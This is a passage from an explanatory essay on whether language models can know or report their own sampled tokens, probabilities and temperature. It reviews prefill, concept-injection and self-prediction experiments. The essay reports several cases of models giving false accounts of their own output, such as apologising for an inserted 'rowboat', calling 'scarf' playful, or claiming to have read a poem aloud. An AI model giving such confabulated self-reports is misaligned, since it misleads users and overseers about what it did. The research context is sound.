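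In a modified GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reasoning in vectors worked better than written reasoning on logic puzzles that required searching through many connected statements. Hao and colleagues found signs that a single vector could represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a model reasoning in words has to commit to one.

Another approach, called soft thinking, feeds back an average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. In the weather example, the next input would be 66.5% "grey", 24.5% "overcast" and 9% "wet". Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested this on three models with 32 billion parameters, and all three did worse on average than with ordinary sampling. One of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 72.1 over eight benchmarks, compared with 78.5 for ordinary sampling and 71.6 for greedy decoding. The models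 mostly behaved as if they had received only the most likely token. This need not contradict Hao and colleagues, because they trained their model to reason in vectors, while Wu and colleagues used models trained on words.

Wu and colleagues got better results than ordinary sampling by adding random noise to the mixture, and *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses the same kind of noise in reinforcement learning. With the noise, randomness from outside the network affects the reasoning again, although no single token is chosen. Without it, these steps involve no random draw, so premise 1 does not apply to them. A plan the network forms during them does not depend on chance, unlike a plan in sampled words. But a sampler normally still picks the tokens of the final answer or tool call.

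### Advance news of a coin toss

A one-hot network that receives 0.70 can infer that its next word is "overcast" before the word is in the text. One could object that this is only like learning the result of a coin toss in advance. Suppose a teacher has agreed to let a coin decide whether the test is on Tuesday or Thursday, and a reliable clairvoyant tells her it will land on Thursday's side. She now knows how the coin will land, but this is not practical knowledge, because she is relying on evidence about something she does not control. Anscombe counts inference as a form of observation, so on this view a network that infers its token from $u$ is still observing, just with earlier evidence.

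The objection is right about the coin, but the teacher still has to write on the board. When she writes "Thursday" because the coin picked it, she knows what she is writing without looking, so her knowledge of her act doesn't depend on having chosen the day herself. It therefore matters whether the network's computation only predicts the token or also produces it.

In the Vicuna experiment, the student only predicts the text, which the original model and the random number determine. The system discards the student's token when it doesn't match, much as Anscombe's detective corrects his list when it differs from the shopping basket. If a one-hot model runs without a checker, its top token goes into the text, so there is no separate result for it to get wrong.

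Draxler, Geyer and colleagues also tried a rule between these two. It keeps a decoder's token that differs from the one the random input would otherwise select, as long as the encoder assigns that token a high enough probability. This increased the number of tokens accepted per pass by 46.5% on average. In those extra cases, the decoder's output determined the wording even though its prediction was wrong.

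A one-hot model running alone is in effect using greedy decoding, with the randomness moved into its input. Under greedy decoding, the ordinary network still gives "grey" a probability of only 66.5%, although the sampler is certain to choose it. A well-trained one-hot network gives "overcast" nearly 100%, so its output reflects how certain the token is to be chosen.

That answers the objection that the network merely learns the outcome early, but it doesn't show that the network has practical knowledge. A pocket calculator also produces its answer instead of predicting it, and nobody would say that it knows what it is doing. The teacher means to write "Thursday" and would correct the board if "Tuesday" were written there. To have practical knowledge of writing "overcast", the network would need something comparable to this intention and readiness to correct mistakes, which receiving $u$ does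 not provide.

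## How a model finds out which token was chosen

Suppose an ordinary model's sampler picks "overcast" after "The weather today was cold and". According to premise 3 of the argument, the network learns this only when "overcast" is fed back as input. According to premise 4, learning it that way is observation. Premise 3 is a claim about the machinery and is fairly easy to check. Premise 4 is harder to assess, because the network keeps a partial record of its state from before the draw and may be able to compare the token with that record.

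### What the next pass receives

The network's next pass begins by converting the ID number of "overcast" into a vector, which is the same wherever "overcast" appears. The vector does not indicate that a sampler picked the word, that the word had a probability of 24.5%, or that "grey" was more likely. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard generation discards the output distribution and passes on only the sampled token.

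But the network can also use information from earlier passes. At each token, every layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key helps determine how strongly a later token draws on this one, and the value is the information the later token receives. The software stores the keys and values for the whole text to avoid recomputing them. For example, when the pass for "overcast" reaches layer 30, it can use layer 30's key and value for "and", which were computed in the pass that produced the odds.

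These stored activations are an incomplete record of that pass. Each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so the cache never includes the last layer's output, the scores or the final probabilities. Each layer can read only its own keys and values from the cache, so results from later layers can reach earlier layers in the next pass only through the chosen token. For example, whatever the network worked out in layer 60 while processing "and" can directly affect layer 60 and above in the next pass, but not layer 20.

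The stored activations from before the draw are the same whether the sampler picks "grey" or "overcast", so they cannot show which it picked. The network could have predicted most tokens in ordinary chat almost perfectly, but only as a forecast made before the draw. Premise 3 is therefore true of ordinary networks.

Normally, the text determines everything in the stored activations. If the same network processes the same text again, it will compute the same keys and values, apart from small rounding differences. A service can therefore delete them after a reply and rebuild them when the user writes again, and the network cannot detect this.

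Zhuang and colleagues built a system that passes on more. After each draw, the next input is a blend of the sampled token's vector and the vectors of its rivals. The weight of token $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{H' p_i + (\beta + 1 - H')\, y_i}{\beta + 1},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others, $H'$ is the entropy divided by its largest possible value, and $\beta$ is a setting. If $\beta$ is 1, then after the draw of "overcast" the next input in the three-word example is 71% "overcast", 25% "grey" and 3% "wet". Across four models and four sets of mathematics, science and coding problems, this raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points. A network in this system still learns the outcome only after the draw, but its input also carries some of the odds. A word that someone else had typed would arrive unblended, so the network could in principle tell the two apart.

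### Whether the stored record makes a difference

The text normally determines a model's stored activations, so researchers have to alter the activations directly to find out whether they affect what the model says about itself. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct in *Latent Introspection*. They used steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that push a model towards a concept, such as cats or death, when added to its activations. They added one to the middle third of the layers while the model processed the opening exchange of a conversation, whose wording they had fixed in advance. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. The wording was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come through the stored activations.

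When the researchers simply asked the question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how stored activations carry information forward and quoted a summary of research on introspection in other models, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The network's late layers also carried information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. In the best condition, the concept read from these layers was correct 99.9% of the time for "programming" but never for cats or bread. With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the explanatory text reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

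Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that reading a concept out of a network in this way shows that the effect of the injection has persisted, not that the model has recognised the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, models often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept, very often "apple". So a network can use its stored activations to answer a question about its past, but the answer may reflect little more than a sign that something was unusual.

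### How models react to their own text

G. and Lindsey tested whether models process their own text differently from other text, without injecting anything in their main experiments. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers to the same 20 questions from itself and from four other chat models, made by Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek and 01.AI. Llama processed each answer as its own reply, as a user's message, and as plain text. In all three forms, the entropy of its output distribution was lowest on its own answers, and the gap was largest when the answers appeared as its own replies. When each of the five models was tested as the reader, it had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. This remained true when all five were told to write as a pirate or a scientist.

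The effect grew with size. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token in models with about 70 billion. Training mattered too. G. and Lindsey compared copies of the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 from successive stages of its training:

| Stage of training | Entropy on its own text, compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| First stage only | No clear difference |
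| Then imitation of example answers | Lower in the model's replies, higher elsewhere |
| Then training on better and worse answers | Lower in all three forms |
| Then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Lower still in all three forms |

The effect appeared before reinforcement learning, even though the two earlier stages do not train the network on replies it has just sampled. This surprised G. and Lindsey, who do not have a full explanation.

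A model can have lower entropy when continuing its own replies without recognising them as its own. Those replies are sampled from its own probabilities, so they mostly contain tokens to which it gives high probability. Perhaps the lack of unlikely tokens is enough to make its next prediction more certain.

G. and Lindsey found evidence that surprise is part of the explanation. They grouped Llama's activations at layer 21 of 80 by how surprising the incoming token was, then averaged each group. The averages formed an orderly curve, so the activations at that layer carry information about surprise. The curves for the model's own replies and for another model's replies lay in almost perpendicular directions, even with the same chat format. The network therefore responds to whether the conversation contains its own text, although the texts also differed.

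Layer 21 can use only what earlier passes had computed by about the same depth, long before they produced their final scores, so its signal cannot come from the previous pass's finished probabilities. The signal must come from an early version of the prediction, or from features of the text that tend to go with surprise.

### From surprise to uncertainty

To measure what a surprising token does, G. and Lindsey kept a text fixed and added a single token to it. They chose the token from 20 positions in the output distribution, from the likeliest to the much less likely, and calculated how the entropy changed at the next step. With $S$ for the token's surprise, $H$ for the entropy before it and $\Delta H$ for the change, the results roughly followed a straight line:

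$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + b.$$

Entropy is average surprise, so the fraction on the right measures how much more surprising the token was than the network should have expected. In the weather example it is −0.51 for "grey", 0.69 for "overcast" and 1.89 for "wet". If $a$ were 0.2 and $b$ were 0, the entropy at the next step would fall by about 10% after "grey" and rise by about 14% after "overcast" and 38% after "wet".

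The slope $a$ was similar for the chat model in a conversation, the same model on web pages, and the base model on web pages. The constant $b$ was close to zero on web pages but strongly negative in conversations. At temperature 1, the excess surprise averages out to zero over many draws, so there is no general drift when $b$ is zero. In conversations, the network became more certain even after a token with no excess surprise.

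To test whether these correlations were causal, the researchers pushed the activations in layers 0 to 39 towards the averages for more or less surprising tokens, without changing the text. Pushing towards high surprise raised the entropy of the output, and pushing towards low surprise lowered it. The network also internally represents its own entropy, but pushing along that representation over a range of 0.93 nats moved the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web pages.

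When an unlikely token is drawn, the network therefore registers in some form that the token was unlikely, and this makes it less certain about what follows. The same thing happens when the network processes web pages, much as a person reading somebody else's letter can be surprised by a word and become less sure how the sentence will end. So the effect does not give the network any special access to its own choices.

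### Prefills that depart from the plan

A clearer test would use words that are not odd in themselves but differ from what the model was about to say. When asked to "think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", a chat model has usually settled on a topic before it produces its first token. G. and Lindsey supplied the start of the reply, a technique called prefilling. They used the opening "Haggis is", taken from the model's own answer to a different request, "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting".

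They did this with eight pairs of open and specific requests, on subjects such as sports, philosophers and inventions. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, entropy over the rest of the reply was higher in all eight cases when the opening followed the open request than when it followed the specific one. In the base model the pattern was reversed, perhaps because the opening narrowed down a reply that could have been about anything. Style cannot explain the chat model's result, because the opening was the same in both conditions and the chat model had originally written it.

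G. and Lindsey then told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its answer. They asked it to answer the question, examine its answer, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled". Before the verdict, they replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those from the paired request, without changing the text of the conversation.

In one version, the model had freely chosen a food and written about it, and correctly reported no prefill. The researchers then swapped in the stored activations from "Describe haggis". In all eight subject areas, the swap produced a false verdict of "prefilled" from some point in the reply. In the other version, the reply did begin with inserted text about haggis. For the five areas in which short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99.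 Swapping in the activations from the matching specific request reduced it below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

G. and Lindsey interpret this as a comparison between the topic the model had intended, stored in the activations at the user's words, and the topic of the reply. A less interesting explanation for part of the result is that the stored activations also represent the request itself. If they represent a request to describe haggis and the reply is about pizza, the reply looks wrong even if the network has no record of an intention. This explanation does not cover the detection before any swap, because a reader who did not know the model's habits would see nothing odd in an answer about haggis to someone who had asked for a food.

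### Two separate mechanisms

G. and Lindsey found that the model's verdict of "prefilled" depends on something other than how surprising the inserted words were. They split the effect of the swap into the part along the model's internal directions for surprise and entropy and the remainder. The remainder alone reproduced the whole effect, while the part along those directions left the verdict unchanged.

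The timing also differs. Surprise affects the output while the text is being written, but the swap could change the verdict even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to analyse that answer. The network apparently makes the comparison only when it has to produce a verdict. So a prefill can make a model less certain without leading it to report anything, and the model can report a prefill without using its representation of surprise.

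*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) found a similar gap in 19 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models answered simple factual questions under greedy decoding. Each time a model produced the word "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "rowboat", and let the model continue. In every model, the next eight tokens were on average 0.06 to 0.54 nats more surprising than usual. But across all models, fewer than 0.1% of replies said that a word had been switched, and the rate was no higher than 1.3% for any single model.

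The models with the largest internal reaction were not the ones that commented most. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had the biggest rise in surprise and remarked on an odd word in 13% of its replies. Qwen2.5-14B had a rise a third as large but remarked on an odd word in 46% of its replies. When models did comment, they usually gave an innocent but false explanation. Qwen2.5-72B apologised for "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!" Gemma 3 27B explained "scarf" as an attempt to be playful. Others blamed a typing error or the user's question.

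This was a harsh test because the program changed every "the", including those in the model's attempts to comment. Between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. The questions did not mention that tampering was possible, and the test did not include the largest commercial models. Still, the replies show that a model can claim a word as its own when it came from another source.

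### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey (2025) reversed this error experimentally in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The study tested nine Claude models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.1, and variants trained to refuse less. The prompt gave the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

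Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the concept of bread to the network's activations while it processed the sentence, before the inserted answer. The vector for bread came from the network's state just before it began a reply to "Tell me about bread", so it resembled the state of a model about to discuss bread. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason for it. It then noticed that its explanation was strange and backed away from it. In another example, the invented reason was more plausible and the model stuck to it.

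Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the model disowned the word less often when Lindsey added the matching concept than when he added nothing or an unrelated concept. Adding the matching concept after the inserted word, during the question about it, had no similar effect. Adding the concept worked best slightly more than halfway up the network. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions, and many other models showed smaller ones.

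A model could answer the question about "bread" by working out afresh from the text what it would probably have said, or by using the prediction it had made at the time. The text was the same in every condition, so the answer must have depended at least partly on the stored activations. Lindsey concludes that some models refer to their earlier "intentions", in the limited sense of stored predictions of their own output.

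This fits internality, one of Lindsey's four criteria for introspection. The other three are that a model's description of its own state must be accurate, depend causally on that state, and involve some internal representation of the state as its own. Internality requires that the state not influence the description through the model's sampled output. A model that writes three sentences about bread and then concludes that it was thinking about bread fails this criterion, because anyone could have drawn the same conclusion from the text.

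The criterion separates two things a model might learn after a token is sampled. The model can learn that the word was "bread" only from the token itself, but some of the evidence about whether "bread" matches what it had been about to say never passes through the output.

Newer models have some ability to detect prefills without any such intervention. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that this ability varies greatly with the setting and depends partly on cues such as style and formatting.

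### Bystander or author

On one interpretation of these experiments, the model is in much the same position as a bystander who can read the whole conversation but has no access to the network. It receives its own words in the same form as a user's, reacts to odd ones as any reader might, and invents a plausible explanation when asked about them. The "rowboat" apology and the reasons for "bread" fit this interpretation well.

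Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a more general doubt in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They tested whether models could tell a concept injected into their activations from a prompt that pushed them towards the same concept. Four open models often reported an injection when there was only the prompt, even when told to distinguish the two. The models may have detected something unusual without having any information about its source. Singh and colleagues also note that a system could follow a simple rule and print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number became too large. Its reports could be reliable even if it had no representation of its own states.

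The same doubt applies to Lindsey's experiment, although theirs did not involve inserted words. Adding bread to the activations for a sentence might make the sentence seem to be about bread, so "bread" would be a sensible answer when the model is asked what the sentence brings to mind. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, which makes it less likely that the injection had simply overwritten the text, but the injection could still have created a false association. Mentioning bread in the prompt would help test this, because it would make the word a natural answer without changing the stored activations, but the study has no such condition.

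On the other reading, the model checks the token against its own earlier state, which the bystander cannot do. Lindsey's results and the swaps by G. and Lindsey support this at least in part. In both experiments the model's opinion changed although the text did not, which could not have happened with a bystander who sees only the text.

The privilege is odd, however, because it depends on being the same network rather than on having written the replies. A second copy of the network that had written none of them could read the same conversation and compute the same stored activations. Without an intervention, it would then give the same answers about whether "bread" was intended. A defender of the second reading could answer that such a copy is not a bystander in the relevant sense, because it recreates the state that led to the reply. Similarly, a person who could rebuild yesterday's thoughts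 exactly by rereading a diary would not be relying on the diary in the way a stranger does.

Even so, the model's check is less specific than that of the teacher at the blackboard. She means to write "Thursday" and can compare what appears with that one word. When the network processed "and", its state supported "grey", "overcast" and "wet" to different degrees, so all three are consistent with that state. The check could identify "bread" as foreign, but both "grey" and "overcast" would pass, so the model still needs the returned token to know that the word is "overcast".

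Premise 4 therefore holds for the cases the argument is about, where the outcome of the draw was uncertain. The objection to it was that the network might have a different kind of access to its own tokens than to other people's text. The experiments find a difference, but it concerns whether a token fits the network's earlier state. The token's identity reaches the network in the same way in both cases.

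### When a real draw looks like an insertion

An unlikely token can also come from the sampler itself. Suppose that "bread" had a probability of one in ten million and the sampler picked it. An ordinary network would then have the same text and stored activations as if a researcher had typed "bread" at that point, and it would compute the same results from them, apart from rounding. It is therefore equally likely to generate text calling the word an accident in either case.

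It might still be a reasonable verdict. If someone inserts a token at a fraction $\varepsilon$ of positions and chooses token $x$ with probability $r(x)$, the odds that a given $x$ is an insertion are

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, r(x)}{(1 - \varepsilon)\, p(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the network gave it. Suppose that one token in a thousand is an insertion and that the person inserting them chooses evenly from 50 words, which include "bread" and "overcast". The odds that "bread" is an insertion are then about 200 to 1. For "overcast" they are about 1 to 12,000. A model that followed this rule would seldom be wrong overall, but it would disown its own rarest draws. If nobody was inserting anything, every such verdict would be false.

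Longer texts give a model better evidence of whether it wrote them. At temperature 1, the surprise of tokens sampled from the model averages out to their entropy. With tokens like those in the weather example, chance would typically move the total surprise of 100 tokens about 6.5 nats above or below the expected total. If another writer's text was 0.2 nats more surprising per token, its total would be 20 nats above the expected one. A network that kept track of this could often tell its own paragraphs from someone else's, but it couldn't do this with a single word.

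Very unlikely tokens do get sampled in practice. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a small reasoning model, describes short bursts of apparently random tokens, such as a Tibetan token in the middle of the model's reasoning about a drawing made of keyboard characters. The most likely token at these points was a sensible one, most often "the". The top three together typically had about 70% of the probability, and much of the rest was spread over a great many extremely improbable tokens. If such tokens together have 0.01% of the probability at every step, a 10,000-token chain of reasoning will contain one on average. In the worst test version of the model, 19.9% of responses contained a suspect token. When the developers barred the sampler from picking tokens with a probability below about one in 100,000, the figure fell to 0.1%.

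After these tokens, the model mostly continued as if they were not there. This is very different from the confusion in Cetoli's experiment, but it does not show that models can tell sampled tokens from inserted ones, because Cetoli's program repeatedly replaced a common word, while the ZAYA1 tokens were isolated. The ZAYA1 model may also have learned to ignore such tokens, because its training rewarded some responses that contained them.

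None of these experiments compares a sampled token with the same token inserted into the same text, but an ordinary network would respond identically to both. G. and Lindsey's measurements of surprise rely on this. They chose the added tokens themselves, but the network would have reacted the same way if the sampler had picked them. Only an additional signal could distinguish the two cases, such as the blended input that Zhuang and colleagues use or the random number that a one-hot network receives.

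A teacher who turns round and finds "Tuesday" on the board can usually tell whether she wrote it by mistake or a pupil wrote it behind her back, because she would have felt her arm move. An ordinary network gets no comparable signal when the sampler chooses a word, so it has only the word and its record of how likely that word was.

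## What a model can report about its own probabilities and temperature

After "The weather today was cold and", the example network gives "grey" a probability of 66.5%. The network's probabilities determine how often each token comes up, but that doesn't show that the network knows them, since the same is true of a loaded die's odds. A model cannot know which token the sampler will pick while the outcome is in doubt, but it might still know how likely each token is. Researchers have mostly tested this by asking models.

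Asking a model about its probabilities is an indirect test, because the model has to answer in tokens. Suppose a user asks how likely the model was to write "grey", and it replies "about 60%". The sampler picked "60" from a second output distribution, which the network computed for a different text. Nothing in the generation loop makes that number agree with the earlier probability. The network can't look up the earlier probability either, because the stored activations don't include it. It has to work out an answer from the partial record that remains, or repeat the computation with the question included in the input.

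Singh and colleagues compare introspection to "reflection" in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also get descriptions of those values and act on them. Neural networks always use their internal states, so using them well isn't evidence that a network represents them. For example, a network that classifies a review as positive or negative computes its answer from its own activations, but this isn't usually called introspection.

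### Choosing at random on request

If a user tells a model to answer "1" with probability 40% and "0" otherwise, the model can comply only if its network assigns "1" a probability of 40% when it answers. The sampler then supplies the randomness. So the request tests whether the network can assign its output a probability that the model can state.

Models are bad at producing outputs that follow a requested distribution. *Failure to Mix* (2025) tested this directly and found that models struggled. According to *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a model can describe the target probabilities correctly and still give heavily biased results when told to flip a coin or roll a die. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 15 kinds of distribution and found that they sampled poorly.

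In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) asked ChatGPT-4 for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the 510 numbers they collected were far from even. With the open LLaMA models, they could also read the network's probability for every two-digit number without sampling. Those probabilities were themselves uneven, so chance in sampling could not explain the errors. The largest models came fairly close to an even spread when the prompt included enough examples, but training a model to follow instructions made its errors larger.

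These are tests of control more than of self-knowledge. Someone who says "seven" too often when asked for a random digit may be aware of the habit. Likewise, a model that understands "40%" but gives "1" a probability of 95% has failed to set its odds, though it might still be able to report them. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that models stay closer to the target when the text contains a run of their actual earlier picks, which they can count.

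### Describing the range of answers

A more direct test is to ask a model what it might have said. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) gave 20 open models factual questions and asked each model to summarize all the answers it considered possible and how likely each one was. An ideal summary might read "most likely Paris, but it could also be Marseille".

To score a summary, the researchers sampled 50 answers from the model at temperature 1. They then took a new answer, hid one word, and had a second model guess the word, once with the summary as a clue and once with the 50 answers. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the two sets of guesses should match. The score measures how much the guesses differ, so a lower score is better.

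Each model tried several methods. It could simply give its most likely answer, describe the range in one go, or receive 20 of its own sampled answers and summarise those. These are some of the scores, multiplied by 1,000:

| Model | Most likely answer only | Range described in one go | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 88 |
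| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B, a reasoning model | 96 | 105 | 90 |

For 15 of the 20 models, the description written in one go was worse than a bare answer that mentioned no uncertainty. The bare answer is a stronger baseline than it sounds. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, gave the same answer every time to half of the questions, and a single answer summarizes those samples perfectly. But when this model reasoned about its options first, on 36% of the questions it listed several possible answers even though its samples all agreed.

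When given 20 samples to read, 19 of the 20 models beat the bare answer. Each model wrote both kinds of summary, so it could evidently describe a spread of answers. Without the samples, it lacked information about the spread, even though its network produces that spread whenever it answers the question.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a single number works little better. *Don't Ask* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models' stated confidence clustered in a narrow, high range and was only weakly to moderately related to their token probabilities.

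### Predicting one's own answers

These failures might come from a lack of practice. Ordinary training does nothing to connect questions about a model's behaviour with the behaviour itself. In *Looking Inward* (2025, first released in 2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to make that connection.

In a typical question, Binder and colleagues asked the model to suppose that someone had asked it for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and to give the second letter of its response. If the model would in fact have said "Togo", the right answer is "o". They asked for a property of the response because a model could otherwise ignore the word "suppose" and just name a country. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They trained each model on 30,000 such questions about its own behaviour, then tested it on kinds of task that the training had left out. GPT-4o's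 accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

They also trained each model on the same kind of facts about a different model. If a model learned to predict itself only from patterns in the examples, another model trained on the same examples should predict it equally well.

| Whose answers | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

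Llama predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. More data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. For the older GPT-3.5, the advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues altered GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old answers.

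Binder and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on probabilities by testing whether a model can predict the spread of its own behaviour. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If asked for the second letter of its answer, it should predict "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. They sampled answers and predictions 20 times each for a set of prompts at temperature 1 and measured the average gap between the two sets of frequencies. On one task with animals, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the gap from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. The improvement is surprising because the training examples contained only the answers given at temperature zero, without the probabilities of other answers. For Llama, the effect was weaker on other properties.

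This looks like knowledge of the odds, but it appears only across many replies. The model outputs "a" in some replies and "e" in others, never "70%", and the researchers find that figure by counting. Because each prediction is itself sampled, the model is right less often than if it always gave the likelier letter.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself. Some layers would compute the animal it would name, and later layers would extract the second letter, so that uncertainty about the animal becomes uncertainty about the letter. If so, the model can have matching odds for the two questions without needing to represent those odds. Simulation would also explain why the trained models could not predict things that depend on a long response, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, and why GPT-4o did not beat simple guessing on the third word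 of its response.

### Twins as a control

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) objected in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Llama and GPT-4o differ too much for a fair comparison. Llama might predict its own outputs well simply because the predictor and the target have the same architecture and training, so the proper control is another model that is almost the same as Llama.

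They tested 21 open models from March 2025 or earlier, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and gave them no special training. Some were near twins, such as copies of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For two candidate words $w_1$ and $w_2$ after a text $C$, the researchers measured the network's real preference directly:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(w_1 \mid C) - \log P(w_2 \mid C).$$

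They then asked the model about the choice, for example which word was the better continuation, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should track its own $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ more closely than they track a twin's.

The more similar two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. This held for news and Wikipedia text, and for strings of random words where no continuation was correct. It also held in a separate experiment on grammar, where the correlation between a model's answers and its own sentence probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

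The questions leave room for doubt, because asking a model which continuation is *better* gives it no reason to use its own probabilities. A good editor asked the same thing would judge the sentence, not how likely she was to have written it. The result shows that ordinary judgements about language don't draw on any special access to those probabilities, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model could report them if trained to. Song and colleagues note that Binder's models had such training and theirs did not.

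On Lindsey's reading of the two studies in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a model predicts itself better than other models predict it because it can use its own learned concepts, but this does not require any explicit awareness of how it processes things. That seems right, and it fits the simulation account, since a twin model has nearly the same concepts and could run nearly the same simulation.

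### Self-prediction in 2026

Later studies have tested predictions of more than single letters. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models without training them to predict themselves. In one task, a model had to name a specified word, from the first to the tenth, of the response it would give to a prompt. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, at 60.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 42.6%. Across all the tasks, some of which involved recognising prompts or giving clues, models did better on themselves than other models did on them (p = 0.021). The comparison averaged over quite different models, so the objection about twins applies here too.

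Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, how it would decide ethical dilemmas after reasoning. Separately, they asked it to decide the dilemmas at once. Its predictions came much closer than these "gut" answers to the choices it made after reasoning. They conclude that the model has access to its later decisions.

Their measure allows a duller explanation. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a true distribution $p$ with a predicted one $q$:

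$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence penalizes overconfidence heavily. Suppose the model chooses option A 70% of the time after reasoning, but 99% of the time when it answers without reasoning. The divergence is 0.78. If the answer without reasoning were an uninformed 50–50 guess instead, the divergence would be only 0.08. A prompt that merely makes the model hedge could therefore produce a large improvement without any self-knowledge. In a separate analysis of another company's model, Qwen3-32B, Naphade and colleagues found that asking for a prediction spread the network's attention more widely over the prompt. They conjecture that this leads to a broader and more careful analysis of the dilemma.

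Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied whether models can predict how editing a prompt would change the frequency of their own behaviour. Their program looked for odd behaviour in real conversations, edited the prompt, and sampled 30 responses to each version to compare how often the behaviour occurred. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the program renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then trained smaller models to predict whether such edits would change how often they behaved in a certain way. Training improved these predictions, including on new kinds of prompt. The researchers do not claim that the models did this through introspection or privileged access to their internal states.

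The other recent findings conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helps others predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model does, even a stronger one. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that models' descriptions of themselves are generic, and finds no improvement in more capable models. The October survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the models were asked, because a network can partly compute an answer it is about to give but cannot, in one pass, run through its behaviour across many conversations.

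### Guessing the temperature

Temperature is a cleaner test case because the sampler applies it after the network has finished, so the network can't detect it within a single pass. A model that reports its temperature correctly must have got that information from outside the pass.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that a model can infer its own temperature and that doing so is a minimal form of introspection. On their "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The definition does not require the model's access to be direct or exclusive to the model.

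It does exclude some reports. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe how it did so, the model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. The obvious source of this claim is human writing about writing, rather than any state of the model.

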